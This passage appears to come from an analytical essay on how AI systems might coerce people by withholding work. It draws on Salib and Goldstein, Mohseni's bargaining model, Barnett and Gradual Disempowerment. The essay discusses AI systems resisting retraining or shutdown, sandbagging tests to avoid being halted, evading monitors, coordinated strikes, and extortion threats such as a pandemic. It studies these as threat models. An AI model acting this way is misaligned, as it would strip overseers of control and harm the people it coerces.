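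How much a system would lose also depends on what it expects to happen anyway. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out that today's law lets a company switch off or retrain any system whose goals differ from the company's. A system that expects this has little to lose. If it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that its developer will replace it next month, a strike that is certain to get it shut down takes away only a 10 percent chance of staying in use. Salib and Goldstein conclude that threatening such a system with further punishment would do little to deter it.

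### What AI might demand

Goldstein argues that more power, autonomy and resources would help a system achieve almost any goal. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It would not want to hurt anyone, but it could always use more computing power, and it would find fewer primes if its developer gave it a different goal. It might therefore demand chips, or a promise not to retrain it. Salib and Goldstein also cite experiments in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals. These experiments show that such conflicts can arise, but not that a model would try to bargain over them.

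If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, any demand will come from whoever controls it, and the argument becomes one about some people using AI to coerce others. That version is easier to accept, because governments and companies already make demands and carry out threats.

### Whether AI systems could act together

An AI system that stops work alone is easy to replace, so AI's power to coerce people depends largely on whether many systems could bargain together. Goldstein describes how they might learn to do this, beginning with strikes at companies that use AI workers. Later they could pool money, hold online votes and use cyberattacks to punish systems that didn't cooperate. Eventually they might raise taxes and fund a police force to protect one another. Very large AI corporations could also give AI systems this kind of collective power. Coercion would require only the strikes,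 although a full-scale war might require much of this organisation.

Copies of one model may need even less organisation to strike, because they would tend to reason alike and could reach the same decision without communicating. But copies do not necessarily share an aim. If each copy cares only about finishing its own task, it does best to keep working while the others strike, because it gains nothing by risking shutdown for them. Their similarity also helps the developer, who can retrain all of them in the same way.

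The size of the group withholding its services also matters. Suppose a country could manage for a month without 30 percent of its AI services, but not without 50 percent. If four unrelated models each provided a quarter of the services, none could coerce the country alone, but any two could do so together. If copies of a single model provided 60 percent, they could coerce the country without help from other models. Salib and Goldstein consider coordination among copies so dangerous that they oppose giving AI systems a right to copy themselves.

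A developer with a copy of an AI model has an unusual way to find out whether it is bluffing, which is to put it in the same simulated dispute a thousand times and count how often it backs down. This works only if the model can't tell the simulation from a real dispute.

### Replacing a system or striking back

Even a united group of AIs could get little from people who could quickly replace its work. Trained staff and downloadable models already offer some of this protection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues, about power more generally, that handing work to AI does not by itself disempower people, who may still have the right to decide, other ways to get the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

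People could also deter AI from striking. Salib and Goldstein argue that an off switch could do this without being perfectly reliable. If a group of systems might gain 20 from a strike but would lose 100 in a shutdown, a switch that worked half the time would give them an expected loss of 50, which is more than the gain. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. They think this would hurt AI much more than people, because most ordinary computing uses other hardware. That advantage will shrink as hospitals and power companies move more of their work onto AI chips. A threat to destroy the chips would then also endanger the people making it, like the rower's threat in Angell's leaky boat.

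People have the most control over the last of the four conditions. They can find out whether a hospital works without AI by switching the AI off for a day, but they may never be sure what goals an AI system has or whether its copies would act together.

### Mohseni's model

These conditions indicate when a threat might succeed. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, by the philosopher Aydin Mohseni (2026), offers a way to calculate how much people could lose. In the model, people and AI divide one unit of resources according to a version of the Nash solution that allows unequal bargaining power. Mohseni then compares people's position under the deal with their position before AI existed, whereas earlier work on bargaining between people and AI had mostly compared peace with war.

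The result depends mainly on five quantities:

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI's independence | The fraction of its full productivity that AI would keep without people's help, from 0 to 1 |
| People's cost of conflict | The fraction of their pre-AI payoff that people would lose if bargaining failed |
| AI's cost of conflict | The output AI would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most it could produce |
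| AI's bargaining power | Other advantages, such as patience, speed and the ability to make commitments, from 0 to 1 |
| Alignment | The weight AI gives to people's payoff compared with its own goal, from 0 to 1 |

For calculations, Mohseni uses this formula for people's payoff:

People's payoff = 1 − e^(−productivity × people's share)

Before AI, people have all the resources and a productivity of 1, so their payoff is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises productivity, so people can reach the same payoff with a smaller share of the resources. AI's output is its capability multiplied by its own share. But if people get too little to keep working and maintain their institutions, AI produces only a fraction of that output, equal to its independence.

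An AI that is indifferent to people will give them resources only to keep their help or to avoid the harm they could do. A deal that improves on people's position before AI is therefore possible only if:

Share people need to match that position < 1 − AI's independence + AI's cost of conflict

AI's capability does not appear directly in this condition. A more capable AI gains more from people's help, but it can also produce more without them, and the two effects cancel out. Capability matters indirectly, because Mohseni assumes that more capable AI will be more independent. A more capable AI would also lose a smaller share of its output in a conflict, unless people's ability to do damage kept pace. If people could destroy 20 units of output, an AI that could produce 100 would lose a fifth of its output, but one that could produce 10,000 would lose only 0.2 percent.

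### An AI that is indifferent to people

Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive for people. They then need a share of 0.25 to match their position before AI, because 4 × 0.25 = 1. If people cannot inflict any loss on AI, exchange can protect them only while AI's independence is below 0.75.

People can get a bad deal even if AI depends on them completely. Suppose AI cannot produce anything without people, has nearly all the bargaining power, and needs to give people only a 0.10 share to keep them productive. Suppose also that conflict would halve people's payoff from its pre-AI level of 0.63 to about 0.32. AI will offer a share of 0.10, which gives people a payoff of 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 0.33. People will accept because this is slightly better than conflict, even though it is just over half of what they had before AI.

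Several assumptions combine to produce this result. The table shows what happens when only one of them changes.

| Case | People's share | People's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| All the assumptions above | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Both sides have equal bargaining power | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| People would lose nothing if bargaining failed | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| People need a 0.30 share to stay productive | 0.30 | 0.70 |

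AI's indifference matters too. A sufficiently aligned AI would give people more than it had to.

Mohseni considers losses that people suffer from fighting, or from AI outbidding them for land, energy and materials. Treating people's reliance on AI as another source of the cost of conflict is an interpretation that isn't in the paper. It seems reasonable, since Mohseni describes a failure of bargaining simply as the two sides no longer cooperating. In the earlier clinic example, doctors found growths in 30 percent of patients before they had AI, but in only 24 percent if they lost it later. Measured by detection rates, the clinic's cost of conflict would be 20 percent of its original rate, without any fighting.

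However, relying on AI does not always let a supplier leave users worse off than before they adopted it. If the doctors' unaided rate had stayed at 30 percent, losing AI would erase their gains from it, but their cost of conflict would be zero. A supplier could demand most of those gains but could not push the clinic below its original position. Pushing users below that position becomes possible when they have lost skills, closed offices or discarded equipment.

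On this reading, Mohseni's formula shows how growing reliance would change the terms. The table gives people's payoff when both sides have equal bargaining power and the other figures stay the same. Their payoff before AI was 0.63.

| Loss if bargaining failed | AI fully dependent on people | AI half independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 50 percent | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 90 percent | 0.74 | 0.57 |

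In the model, when bargaining power is equal, people benefit from an AI that depends on them fully, even if they rely on it heavily. They end up worse off than they started only when they rely on AI almost completely and it is already half independent of them. In that case, an AI that still needs people could coerce them.

Mohseni also traces a hypothetical path along which AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all rise, as does the harm people would suffer in a conflict. Exchange stops protecting people when AI's independence reaches only about 0.34, though a better deal would remain possible until about 0.67. The path is not a forecast, and exchange would protect people for longer if AI's bargaining power rose more slowly. Still, people who watch only for the moment when AI no longer needs them may miss the earlier point at which exchange stops protecting them.

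### Competition, chokepoints and halting development

Competition among AI systems would help people a great deal in this model. Suppose several indifferent AIs each want to work with people, who can choose only one. Mohseni shows that the AIs will bid until people's share equals 1 minus the AIs' independence. In the example, people dealing with half-independent AIs would get a share of 0.50 and a payoff of about 0.86. If the AIs were 80 percent independent, the share would be only 0.20 and the payoff about 0.55, which is worse than before AI. Competition gives people a larger share for their help but does not make the help more useful. Mohseni adds that copies of one model, or several models run by one developer, may bargain together instead of bidding.

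Competition among people weakens their bargaining power. If AI can get the same help from any of several similar groups, they will undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal, however badly AI needs the help. If ten countries could each host the data centres that AI needs, for example, any country that asked for more would lose the business to another. The countries can avoid this by controlling the supply jointly, just as Emerson's weak players gained power by forming a coalition.

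A chokepoint helps the people who control it, but not necessarily anyone else. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5 percent of the population controls the computing that AI needs. Even if AI cares nothing for people, the elite stays better off than before AI until AI's independence reaches about 0.92. Everyone else needs AI to have an alignment of 0.81 to be better off when it is half independent. Most of this gap comes from Mohseni's assumptions that the rest of the population has less bargaining power and would lose much more in a conflict. If they matched the elite in both respects, they would need no alignment at that level of independence.

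People could also refuse to let AI become more powerful. In Mohseni's model, they can halt development and keep the current deal, including the AI services they already use. They will halt if they expect the next deal to be worse for them. Sometimes another deal would leave both sides better off than halting, but people could not trust a stronger AI to keep its promise. Binding commitments would solve this problem, and people would get better terms by negotiating them while they could still threaten to halt.

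Modest improvements in alignment may make such wasteful halts more common. In one example, AI becomes 50 times as capable between the two deals, and Mohseni varies how independent it becomes and how much bargaining power it gains. People halt wastefully in 65 percent of cases when the AI is indifferent and in 86 percent when its alignment is 0.8. The share rises because the current deal is better, so people have more to protect. The wasteful halts disappear once alignment reaches 0.998.

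A threat to halt also gives AI a reason to hide its abilities. If people would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, even a well-meaning one might deliberately do badly on tests to avoid being halted. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone. The model treats people as a single decision-maker. Halting would be harder in practice, because a government that stopped its own companies might only let another country's companies take the lead.

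Competition can also reward AI systems that keep more for themselves. Suppose each variant of a model spreads in proportion to the resources it keeps, and aligned variants give people a quarter of their resources while misaligned ones give nothing. If monitors catch a misaligned variant 60 percent of the time and take 30 percent of its resources, its expected loss is 18 percent, less than the 25 percent an aligned variant gives up, so it spreads. If they catch it 90 percent of the time, its expected loss rises to 27 percent and it dies out. Developers currently decide which models survive, so this result matters more for a future in which AI systems own resources and copy themselves.

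### Trade under legal rights

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems some of those resources. They think that people and advanced AI would otherwise face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. In their illustration, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

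An agreement between humans and AI systems not to attack each other would be worthless, because the winner of a war could ignore the courts. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend letting AI systems make ordinary contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, much as corporations can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal that small. If each trade were worth 3 units to each side, 1,667 trades would give each side slightly more than a successful surprise attack would.

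Salib and Goldstein leave impatience out of this sum and say that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed. But if a party values each trade 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only about 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from an attack. The argument works better when trades are frequent. At a discount of 5 percent a year, an endless series of daily trades would be worth about 22,000.

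They also expect trade to remain worthwhile after AI is better than people at every task. Their example is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300, because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI that was short of computing power might pay people to maintain its servers. But if it were short of energy, which people also need to live, it might do better to take the energy and let them starve.

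The proposal is meant to prevent violence, and it might succeed without preventing coercion. A right to make contracts includes a right not to renew them. Hirschman traced the influence effect to every state's right to stop its trade, and AI systems would gain a similar right. A court could make an AI finish a year's work at a hospital, but it could not normally make the AI accept the same price the next year. If the hospital had let its staff go by then, it might have to accept much worse terms.

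Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AI systems could lose their contracts and property if they invested in weapons or political influence, or improved themselves without oversight. Such penalties could also deter a strike, because a system with savings and future income has something to lose, unlike one that expects its developer to replace it next month. Rights could therefore make AI systems' threats to stop work legal but also less reckless.

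Mohseni objects that these institutions would last only while AI gained enough from people or feared them enough. This is a strong objection to relying on rights permanently, but a weaker one while AI still needs people, when trade can benefit both sides and courts can still enforce their judgements.

### Weak reasons to harm people

Barnett's Effective Altruism Forum post *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) argued that even an AI with strange goals would usually do better to obey the law. He gives the example of an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it stole, people might switch it off and it would make no more paperclips, but if it could own property, it could earn money and buy them. Barnett expects AI systems to find it easier to harm people as people become less powerful, but also to have less reason to do so. Hunter-gatherers, for example, seldom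 get in anyone's way today because they don't run the world's governments.

Farmers took most of the land that hunter-gatherers once used because they wanted it, not because the hunter-gatherers were a threat. Similarly, an AI with little reason to attack people might still have a reason to demand their electricity.

A commenter on Barnett's post objected that a peaceful settlement can amount to extortion. An AI could offer not to release a pandemic in return for a doubling of its wealth, and people might prefer to pay. The same AI, or another one, could make a much larger demand five minutes later. Barnett replied that extortion might happen but would probably not leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much new wealth. He thought people could still retire comfortably.

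Mohseni's model shows why new wealth alone does not settle this. In the example where people fell from 0.63 to 0.33, AI had made their resources four times as productive. A share of 0.40 would have left them much better off than before, but they had too little bargaining power to get it. Mohseni does agree with Barnett that if people could go back to their old lives at no cost, and AI did not take what they needed, they would never have to accept less than they had before. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people will still have those lives to return to.

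Mohseni also agrees that an AI with limited goals would have little reason to harm people who wanted only to consume goods and services. People who also want to be able to correct AI are harder to satisfy. The more likely they are to change an AI's goals, the more the AI would have to care about these people to accept correction.

### Influence lost without a threat

People could lose much of their influence even if no AI system demanded anything. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people's work and thought. As AI takes over that work, it may weaken both formal controls, such as voting, and the informal influence people have because they are needed. For example, a government has less reason to keep workers healthy, educated and willing to cooperate if it gets most of its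 money from taxing data centres instead of workers.

Protection against coercion may not stop workers from losing influence. A company that can easily switch AI suppliers is harder to coerce, but it may also replace its staff sooner, and the workers then lose influence without anyone having threatened them. Keeping staff who can work without AI helps with both problems, because it gives people a better fallback and employers a reason to keep listening to them.

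*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption. But people could lose some influence even if progress stopped now, because companies could go on replacing workers for years with the models they already have.

Gradual disempowerment could also make later coercion easier. A company might automate a power station and dismiss its staff just to save money, but the automation would make AI less dependent on people, and the dismissals would make people more dependent on AI. Either change would worsen people's terms in Mohseni's model.

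### Coercion as an alternative to takeover

An AI system that could get what it wanted by threatening to stop work would have less reason to seize power by force. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. On average, AI would get 40 percent of the original resources from a war, so it would prefer any peaceful arrangement that gave it more.

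Suppose two AI systems face this choice. Peace without leverage would give one of them 30 percent of the resources and the other 45 percent, but either could get 55 percent with leverage.

| Peaceful share without leverage | What the system does without leverage | What it does with leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | Attacks | Coerces |
| 45 percent | Cooperates | Coerces |

Leverage over people prevents a war with an AI system that would otherwise have attacked them, but it also leads a system that would otherwise have cooperated to coerce them. Whether people are safer overall depends on how many systems of each kind there are. If few would ever have attacked, people's growing reliance on AI would mostly add the danger of coercion.

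Coercion is also unattractive for a system that people can still switch off, because it has to reveal what it wants, and people may respond by shutting it down and checking every similar model. A secret attack gives no such warning, so a system would choose leverage over violence only if it could survive making its demand. As the commenter on Barnett's post pointed out, an AI might be able to benefit from a pandemic it started secretly, even if it could not publicly threaten to start one.

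What AI demands matters as much as how often it succeeds. If it asks for money to spend on paperclips, giving it the money makes people poorer but does not necessarily make AI more dangerous. If it asks for control of data centres, the concession might raise its chance of winning a war from 50 to 80 percent. It could then expect to get 64 percent of the resources by going to war, so a deal that gave it 55 percent would no longer be enough to prevent one.

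An AI that needs people to run power stations and make chips would badly damage itself by killing them, so it has a strong reason to prefer threats to violence. That reason lasts only as long as the need, which the AI could end by using its leverage to obtain robots, automated chip factories and its own power supply. People choosing among concessions would therefore be safer giving up a large sum of money than a small amount of control over what the AI still needs from them.
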